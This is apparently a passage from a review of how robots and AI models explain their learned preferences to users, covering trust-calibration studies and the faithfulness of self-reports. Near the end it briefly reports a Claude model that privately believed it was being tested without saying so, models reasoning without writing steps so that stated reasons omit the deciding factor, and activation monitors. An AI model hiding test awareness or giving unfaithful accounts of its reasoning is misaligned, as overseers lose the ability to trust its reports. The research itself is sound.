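Editing the estimate and explaining the question helped by similar amounts on their own, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. H6 was not supported, but 12 rankings are too few to establish a modest preference, and both versions with explanations had better average rankings than both versions without.

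Explanations also lowered workload for people who answered questions, from about 25 to 17 out of 100, but did not significantly lower it for people who guided the arm. Two paths may differ in height, tilt and distance from several objects, and a person who knows that only the laptop matters for a question can ignore the rest. The benefit was probably smaller with the arm because people still had to move the cup. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for people who answered explained questions and 31.7 for people who gave explained demonstrations in the earlier study. With physical demand excluded, the two groups' workload scores were much closer, at 20.1 and 22.7, and did not differ significantly.

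As in the earlier study, the explanation changes the robot's reasoning as well as the person's. After naming the laptop, the robot treats her answer as if laptop distance were the only thing she considered. The improvement in the learned reward could therefore come from better answers, a better interpretation of them, or both. The original demonstrations also came from a simulated teacher, and the robot again always named the right feature. In the researchers' simulations, however, it sometimes misdiagnosed a feature that the teacher had shown well. It then erased what it had correctly learned, which left it with a worse reward until the teacher's answers made up for the loss.

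The simulations also showed that when the teacher had neglected one feature, explained questions helped most at the beginning, but the learned reward then got worse as the questions continued. Answers about laptop distance alone can establish that farther is better, but not how much tilt the user would accept to get farther away. The robot becomes surer that laptop distance matters and keeps raising the weight it gives to it. Because the method limits the overall size of the weights (their squares can add up to at most 1), the other weights have to shrink. If the weight on laptop distance reaches 0.8, the weight on levelness can't be more than 0.6, even if the teacher showed clearly that levelness matters most. The researchers suggest widening the focus once the robot has resolved its first doubt, but they haven't tested when to do so or whether changing the instructions would confuse people.

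### Questions that show what the robot knows

A person can also draw conclusions from the robot's questions. *Here's What I've Learned* gives the example of a robot that puts away dishes. It already knows where to stack them but not how high to carry them. To learn the most, it shows one path that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and leaves them unstacked. The robot learns about height from the user's choice, but she may think that it doesn't know where the dishes go.

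The researchers modelled this by assuming that people expect a robot's questions to resemble what it has learned:

P(question | estimate) ∝ exp(−‖features shown − features learned‖²)

Both sets of features include an average and a spread. Suppose the robot has learned a stacking error of 0 with no spread, and a height of 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. Its question shows two paths with heights of 0.2 and 0.8, whose average and spread match its height estimate exactly. If only one of the paths stacks the dishes, the stacking error is 0 for one and 1 for the other, so its average and spread are both 0.5. The squared mismatch is 0.25 + 0.25, which gives the question a score of e^−0.5, or 0.61. If both paths stack the dishes, there is no mismatch and the score is 1. The robot still learns about height from the second question, and the user can see that it has learned to stack.

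A robot that considered only this model could end up asking questions whose answers teach it little. The researchers therefore had it choose the question with the highest value of

information gained + λ · (the person's belief in the robot's actual estimate)

where λ sets the importance of keeping her informed. The second term comes from the model above, applied to the last few questions. As the robot learns, it has less information left to gain, so this term gradually takes over and the questions turn into a kind of progress report. In simulations, this robot learned as fast as one that asked only for information. Purely informative questions told simulated users no more about the robot's learning than random questions did, and purely revealing questions taught the robot no more than random ones.

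In an online study, 50 people watched a robot arm ask revealing questions and correctly judged which of three preferences it was unsure about. Ten others then taught a real arm three tasks, with eight questions per task. They found questions chosen with the combined rule easier to answer and more revealing than purely informative ones, but they saw no significant difference in how well the robot learned what they wanted.

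As in the scout game, knowing the robot's estimate doesn't help a person say which path she likes. That knowledge should matter more when she can decide what to teach next. In a follow-up study, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 purely informative questions, the ten participants were unsure whether it had learned anything in particular. After 12 questions chosen with the combined rule, they recognised that it didn't know which cup they wanted but did know where to put it. But they had no other way to tell the robot about the cup, so the study couldn't show whether this knowledge would have made them better teachers. The study also didn't include a robot that said in one sentence that it was unsure about the cup.

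### Correcting the robot's reasons

All these methods start from what the robot is uncertain about, but a robot can also be wrong about something it is confident in. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, describes REVEALE, a way for a person to check and correct the reasons behind a learned reward.

Their example is a self-driving car that has learned from drivers who stopped for people walking dogs but never met a dog on its own. The car may have learned to stop for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object at all, because each rule fits everything it has seen. A human tester asks it to explain its reward in a familiar situation, such as a person crossing with two dogs. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, a later overview by the same researchers, gives a sample answer that assigns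 0.25 to the pedestrian, 0.15 to the dogs, 0.5 to the two together, and 0.1 to other objects. From the low number for dogs, the tester can tell that the car might not stop for a stray, without having to put a dog in front of it.

The tester rejects the explanation. The car then explains another reward function that fits its data, and the tester picks the explanation closer to the right reasoning. The car rules out every reward function whose explanation would be more like the rejected one, and repeats the process until its explanations pass all the tests.

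If the pairs of explanations were random, each choice would halve the possibilities on average, so four choices would eliminate about 94% of them. In practice, Mahmud and colleagues needed 64 choices to reach the best accuracy with weighted sums and 256 with neural networks, which is a lot for a person with other work to do. With a weighted sum, a tester who could give the correct explanation herself would need to do so only once, but that is because the correct explanation is the list of weights.

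The form of the explanation mattered a great deal. In the dog-walking task, the best possible average score was −2.00, and a car that learned without explanations scored −4.19. With feedback on explanations that gave each feature's influence and its direction, the car scored −2.01. Saliency maps show how strong an influence is but not whether it is good or bad, so the tester could confirm that dogs mattered and the car could still be wrong about which way. With feedback on these maps, it scored −15.6.

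Mahmud and colleagues report no tests with people, and they assume that the tester's judgements are accurate. The version for weighted sums is especially sensitive to mistakes. It gives a probability of zero to any reward function that conflicts with even one judgement, so a single mistake could permanently rule out the right one. In the study of reward design, many people made mistakes at this kind of task when they had only the reward functions to go on.

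### When the robot's view sways the teacher

Showing someone the robot's reasoning may also change the feedback meant to correct it. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) studied this with online workers who taught a computer model to predict whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. The model chose which cases to ask about, a method called active learning. One group only gave answers. Another saw the model's prediction and judged whether it was right. A third also saw a bar chart of the five features that most influenced the prediction, such as occupation and marital status. Everyone taught both a beginner model and a nearly finished one, with 20 cases for each.

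Ghai and colleagues found that explanations let people give richer feedback than a simple answer. But explanations also added mental workload and could anchor people's judgement, pulling it towards the model's prediction. Anchoring is especially harmful in active learning, because people give feedback on the cases where the model's predictions are least certain and so least worth following. People's reactions also varied with their knowledge of the task, their experience with AI and how much they enjoyed demanding thought.

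A user may be harder to sway than the workers were, because she is the authority on what she wants, while they had to guess someone's income. But the coffee teacher has probably never decided exactly how far a cup should stay from a laptop. If the robot says that she seems happy with ten centimetres, she may agree because ten sounds reasonable and agreeing is easy.

### Stating a doubt or reporting the whole estimate

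A statement of doubt avoids some of this risk, because "I'm not sure about the laptop" gives the teacher no number to agree with. It is also short and shows her where to direct her effort. None of these experiments compared it with a full list of weights, so the case for preferring it is partly inference. That case is strongest while she is still teaching, when the robot has correctly identified what it doesn't know and she can respond by showing or choosing something.

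When she has to settle a trade-off, the robot needs to mention the competing feature as well as its doubt. For example, it could ask whether she would accept a slight tilt to keep the cup farther from the laptop. This adds only a few words and asks for the comparison that was missing from the explained questions.

A robot that reports only its doubts won't reveal mistakes it is confident about. Suppose the teacher demonstrates on a narrow table, where she has to pass the cup ten centimetres from the laptop every time. Because the distance hardly varies, the robot could conclude that she was paying attention to it and wants the cup there. A robot using Merker and colleagues' method would then ask her nothing about the laptop. She could find the mistake only if the robot reported what it believed about features it considered settled, so a fuller report is worth her time before she leaves the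 robot to work alone.

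## What explanations do to trust, and whether they report the estimate truthfully

An explanation can make a user more willing to trust the coffee robot to work alone without making that trust more justified. Researchers distinguish reported trust, which is what people say in a rating or questionnaire, from reliance, which is what they do, such as following the robot's advice. Neither alone shows whether trust is calibrated to the robot's reliability. To test that, researchers need to use a robot that is sometimes wrong and check whether people trust it less when it is.

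People don't always notice changes in their own trust. In Rosenthal and Carter's (2020) *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, participants supervised a robot while doing a second task. An explanation affected their trust at first, but the effect faded after they had watched the robot several times. The two-task design also detected changes in trust that their survey answers missed. This is a reason for caution about the higher trust people reported in cars that explained themselves in advance and in robot arms that marked their guess on a screen, because both results came from ratings.

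A person can also trust a robot in one respect and doubt it in another. *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), a study with 798 participants, found that trust divides best into two parts, one about being reliable and capable and one about being ethical. Trust can divide in a similar way over the narrower values in a value estimate. The coffee teacher may be sure that the arm won't drop the cup but doubt that it gives the laptop enough weight, and a question about the robot's ability wouldn't reveal her doubt.

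### Watching a robot open bottles

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared several kinds of explanation for a robot that opened medicine bottles with safety caps. The robot learned from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors. It combined a planner, which encoded the usual order of steps such as grasping, pushing and twisting, with a neural network that predicted the next step from the forces on the robot's gripper.

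The 150 participants watched one video in which the robot opened a bottle and one in which it failed. Some saw only the videos. Others also saw a live display of the planned steps, the forces on the gripper, or both. A fifth group read a short text at the end, for example that the key actions were pushing the cap three times and twisting it three times. Everyone then rated how much they trusted the robot to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new video without explanations and repeatedly chose the robot's next action from eight options.

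| What people saw | Trust (out of 100) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 71.7 | 48% |
| Planned steps | 81.9 | 64% |
| Forces | 75.7 | 54% |
| Planned steps and forces | 82.6 | 64% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59% |

Seeing the planned steps, with or without the forces, significantly raised both people's trust and their accuracy in predicting the robot, compared with watching the videos alone. Seeing only the forces raised neither. The text summary improved predictions but not trust. Edmonds and colleagues think that watching the plan unfold gives people a sense that the robot is making rational decisions. The summary also came later and contained less detail than the live display, and those differences, rather than its wording, may explain why it didn't raise trust.

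Edmonds and colleagues treat accurate predictions of a robot's behavior as a second measure of trust. Such predictions are closer to a measure of understanding, since someone who doesn't trust a robot could correctly predict that it will fail.

It's unclear whether the extra ten points of trust were deserved. The researchers had the robot attempt each bottle 31 times, but they compared the trust ratings only with one another, not with how often the robot succeeded. People also trusted the robot just as much when the display showed only the planned steps and left out the forces. This is uncomfortable because the robot worked best when it used both, and on the bottle with the most complex lock the force network did better than the planner.

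### Knowing when to ignore the robot

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) varied a robot's reliability and its explanations, and measured both people's reported trust in the robot and their reliance on it. Their analysis covered 140 people who searched buildings with a simulated robot. The robot scanned each building and said whether it was safe to enter without protective gear. Putting the gear on took about 30 seconds, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and restarted the mission.

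One version of the robot was always right, and another sometimes missed gunmen because its camera was faulty. Each participant worked with one version, which gave its recommendation alone, with a confidence level (such as 78%), or with a description of what its sensors had found. Explanations made a large difference when the robot was faulty, but no significant difference on any measure when it was always right.

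| Faulty robot | Bare recommendation | With confidence level | With sensor findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (out of 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Recommendations followed | 74% | 85% | 82% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 92% | 87% |
| Missions completed | 52% | 97% | 94% |

The trust ratings look badly calibrated. People who got explanations trusted the faulty robot almost as much as others trusted the perfect one, which was rated between 6.18 and 6.57. But the decisions of people with explanations were better calibrated. The faulty robot was wrong about 17% of the time, so a person who always followed it would have been right about 83% of the time. People with explanations did better than that, and people without them did worse.

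The averages also allow a rough estimate of which advice people rejected. A correct decision means either following good advice or rejecting bad advice, and it follows that

share of decisions in which people rejected bad advice = (correct − followed + bad advice) / 2

With confidence levels, this is (0.92 − 0.85 + 0.17)/2, or 0.12. People therefore rejected about 70% of the bad advice and only about 4% of the good advice. With bare recommendations, they rejected a little over 40% of the bad advice and 22% of the good. These figures are approximate because restarted missions changed the mix of decisions. The explanations helped people decide when to follow the robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that this made the robot more useful to people, so they trusted it more.

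The robot's confidence level could help people spot its mistakes because the robot tended to be less confident when it was wrong. When the camera missed a gunman, for example, the microphone might still pick up a hostile conversation, and the conflict between the two lowered the robot's confidence.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations that gave people less help of this kind. In the online study, 286 people answered multiple-choice questions about imaginary characters, such as what a character would probably prefer. A virtual robot suggested an answer to each of the 14 main questions and was wrong on five. Each person got one of seven kinds of explanation or none. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and when a suggestion was wrong, its explanation supported the wrong answer.

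People rated counterfactual explanations highest for explainability, at 177 out of a possible 210. These explanations described the second most likely answer and what would have to change to make it the best one. A table of probabilities scored lowest, at 145, below the 158 for no explanation. But the kind of explanation had no significant effect on reported trust, on correct answers, or on how often people accepted the robot's advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.

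Silva and colleagues also found that people who considered the robot more explainable trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.56. This correlation is weak evidence that explanations create trust, because the researchers assigned the explanations at random and trust didn't differ between the groups. People who like robots may rate them highly on everything.

The two studies seem to disagree about confidence scores because they measured different things. A probability on its own can feel like a poor explanation and still help someone decide whether to put on body armour. It helps only if it tends to be lower when the robot is wrong.

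Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023), in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, tested whether people can use such a warning by attaching irrelevant reasons to wrong advice. Seventeen people directed a virtual self-driving car through a city with help from an assistant whose advice was wrong 30% of the time after the first practice run. They knew to look out for irrelevant reasons, such as turning left because it was nearly noon. They accepted significantly less wrong advice when the reason was given as a sentence than when it was given as a saliency map. However, more than a quarter did at least as well with another format, and several people's favourite format was the one they did worst with. Letting users choose their favourite kind of explanation may therefore make some of them worse at spotting a robot's mistakes.

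Real mistakes don't come with planted clues, but a user can check a value estimate against what she knows about her own wants, even if she has no idea whether the robot's camera works. If the coffee robot says it gives the laptop little importance, its teacher can tell that it shouldn't work near one.

### Sharing a person's values and explaining them

When a robot learns from someone and also explains itself, she may trust it because of the explanation or because it now does what she wants. Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied the second cause alone. Their robots recommended whether to send an armoured robot into a building before the participant's character, which protected the character but took time. The robots didn't explain the weights behind their recommendations.

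Participants decided for themselves how much they cared about health and time. The robots scored each option with a weighted sum of the two costs:

R = −w_health · (health lost) − w_time · (time lost)

The two weights add up to 1. One robot assumed the person's weights matched its own. A second learned the person's weights and used them to predict whether she would follow its advice, but based that advice on its own weights. A third learned her weights and adopted them. Everyone completed a 40-building mission with each robot, in varying order.

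In one experiment, with 24 students, the robots started with no information about what people wanted.

| | Keeps its own weights | Learns the person's weights but keeps its own | Adopts the person's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed (out of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload on the NASA-TLX | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

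People trusted the robot that adopted their weights significantly more than the other two, and found it less frustrating. The second robot learned their weights but did not act on them, which gave almost no benefit. The differences in team performance were not significant.

The number of recommendations a person follows is an imperfect measure of reliance here, because someone who always wants the armoured robot will agree with a robot that always recommends it, even if she ignores the recommendation.

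In the other experiment, with 30 students, the robots started with a good estimate based on earlier participants. Average trust was between 0.71 and 0.73 for all three robots, presumably because there was little left to adapt to. People were less willing to rely on the robot that adopted their weights than on the one that never learned. Bhat and Shi suggest that its small adjustments made it less predictable. Explaining each adjustment might have helped, but they didn't test this.

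These results make it harder to conclude that explanations are why people trust a robot that is learning from them. In the scout game, explanations also improved the scouts' estimate, so a rise in trust could have come from the explanations or from the better estimate, though the players' trust didn't differ. To separate the two, researchers could compare robots that adopt a person's weights with robots that don't, and have half of each kind explain their weights. If trust is calibrated, explanations should lower it when the robot's weights conflict with the person's, even though a designer who expects explanations always to raise trust would count that as a failure.

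*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a robot that explains why it isn't doing what the person wants. Thirty-eight people played a firefighting computer game with a robot teammate, whose help they needed for some of the fires. Halfway through, they called the robot and it declined because it was helping someone leave the building, which the players couldn't see. It told half of them "I'm busy" and told the others that it had to help someone evacuate first. In both cases it came back after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was identical.

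| Trust (out of 10) | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| At the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| At the end | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation didn't prevent the drop in trust, but trust recovered almost completely afterwards. Without the explanation, only about half of the lost trust returned. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a refusal straight away and think about the reason later.

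A longer questionnaire supports this less well. Average scores fell by 6.4 points in the group without an explanation and by 5.8 in the group with one. Only the larger fall was statistically significant, but the two falls are too similar to show that the explanation protected trust. Both measures also rely on players' own reports of trust. Players kept calling the robot, but that is weak evidence that they wanted to rely on it, because they couldn't put out some fires without it.

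The robot's reason was true, but the players could not check it. An idle robot could have sent them the same message, and their trust would presumably have recovered just as well.

### From stored weights to sentences

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the robot's behaviour. The scouts' trade-off messages are faithful almost by design. A program reads the four weights that the planner uses and puts them into a template, so a false message would require a programming error. (A faithful message can still reveal little about the weights, as the "top 1%" messages did.)

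Faithfulness is much harder to guarantee when the estimate is inside a neural network, as in Mehta and Losey's robot, because there are no longer four numbers to read. A language model could write a fluent description of the robot's estimate of what its user wants, but it might only be a plausible guess. Silva and colleagues point out that explanations in explainable AI don't necessarily reflect how the system made its decision.

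*Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes a way to check this when a language model makes the choices itself. The researchers asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 characters. For example, the models had to decide which of two cereals Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, would prefer. The procedure had three steps:

1. The model made 100 choices for each character between options that differed in several attributes.
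2. The researchers used logistic regression to find the weights that best accounted for those choices. This is much like the calculation by which the scouts infer a player's weights from her answers.
3. They asked the model how heavily it had weighed each attribute and compared its answers with the weights from the second step.

The correlation between the stated and estimated weights was 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then trained the models on examples of accurate reports about other choices, and the correlations rose to 0.71 and 0.70. Squaring the correlations for GPT-4o shows that its reports captured about 21% of the variation in its estimated weights before training and about 50% afterwards.

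So the models had some access to their own reasons and could learn to report them better. Anthropic's research site, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, also describes evidence from October 2025 that language models can introspect on their internal states. But a correlation of 0.7 would be poor for a robot's report of its value estimate, because many individual weights would be noticeably off and the user couldn't tell which. The two OpenAI models are also old, so these figures may not hold for current ones.

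Researchers could run the same test on a robot by having it choose between many pairs of plans, working out which weights best predict its choices, and comparing those weights with its explanation. If the robot uses a neural network, its choices may not follow any weighted sum, so even the best-fitting weights would only be an approximation.

### Reading the network instead of asking it

Another approach translates a model's internal activity into text instead of relying on the model's own account of itself. A language model's state at any moment consists of long lists of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model at Anthropic. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that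 description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

This is like judging an explanation by its distortion, except that the reader is another network. Leaving something important out of a description would make the reconstruction worse, so training pushes the pair to include it. But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand. A description could contain a false statement that doesn't harm the reconstruction, or a phrase that the second network interprets differently than a person would.

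In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions nevertheless became more informative during training. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and confirmed their findings with other methods. The descriptions also revealed what a model had inferred about its user, such as gender or occupation. A display of a value estimate would need this kind of information, but the researchers didn't test the method on a robot's estimate of someone's weights.

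Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved further in this direction. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now focuses less on fully explaining neural networks and more on safety work that can be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. It has also put a lot of work into investigating why models misbehaved, since the answer often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

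Lindsey also gives a reason not to depend on what models write about their own reasoning. As models become more capable, they can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. A robot controlled by such a model could give written reasons that omit the consideration that decided its plan.

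### Showing people what a chatbot has inferred about them

Even an accurate display may not make people comfortable. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes an interface that showed people a chatbot's internal model of them, including its guesses about their demographic group. Some participants were surprised that the model existed. Nine found it engaging or interesting, but five called the demographic guesses uncomfortable, and seven worried about losing privacy.

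Few of these worries were arguments for hiding the user model. One participant said, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it." Another pointed out that without the dashboard, people wouldn't know how much the chatbot had inferred. The participants' discomfort could even be a sign of calibrated trust, if they had assumed that the chatbot knew nothing about them.

A household robot's estimate of someone's values could become sensitive as the robot learns more tasks, even though a weight on keeping coffee away from a laptop is less personal than a guess about someone's gender. For example, a visitor might infer from a high weight on moving slowly near the bed that someone in the house is ill. The robot may therefore have to consider who else can see or hear its explanation. None of the experiments on value estimates tested this.

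### Why a convincing false report is worse than none

Suppose the coffee robot's laptop weight is 0.5, but a language model tells the teacher it is 2. In the earlier two-path example, a weight of 2 would make the robot detour around the laptop. The teacher is satisfied and leaves the room, but the robot takes the direct path. Without a report, she would probably have stayed to watch it carry at least one cup.

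The opposite mistake, reporting a weight that is too low, can damage a correct estimate. If the actual weight is 2 and the report gives 0.5, she may keep pushing the arm away from the laptop until the weight is far too high. The robot would then tilt the cup to stay a few centimetres farther from the laptop than she wanted. A false report can also make her doubt her own teaching, since she can't tell whether the robot learned badly or misreported what it learned.

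An imperfect report is still useful if it helps users catch more mistakes than the checks it replaces. Imagine 20 robots that have each learned a wrong weight. Users who watch the robots work notice 15 of the mistakes. If they read reports instead, and the reports describe the wrong weight accurately for 14 of the robots, they miss one more mistake than before, even though most of the reports were true. Users who did both would catch more, but a convincing report gives them a reason to stop watching.

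People are also poor judges of how much an explanation has told them. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people who got only a confidence level felt that they understood how the robot made decisions, although the number gave them no information about that. They could avoid the robot's mistakes but couldn't have worked out that its camera was broken. Wang and colleagues found this concerning and acknowledge that they never tested whether anyone actually understood.

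If designers test many wordings and keep the one people trust most, they may choose one that is convincing but inaccurate. It is safer to check accuracy first and compare trust only among the explanations that pass. For a robot that stores its estimate as weights, the simplest solution is to let a language model choose the words but take every number and comparison from the estimate. A program could then check that the finished sentence ranks the goals in the same order as the estimate.

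If a robot has no stored weights, its maker has to test its claims against its behaviour, and can do so before users hear them. For example, a robot that claims a laptop weight of 2 should take the detour on a table where that weight makes the detour better. The test has to include situations in which the robot would take a different path if its claim were false. An empty table wouldn't reveal a false claim, because the laptop weight doesn't affect the path there.
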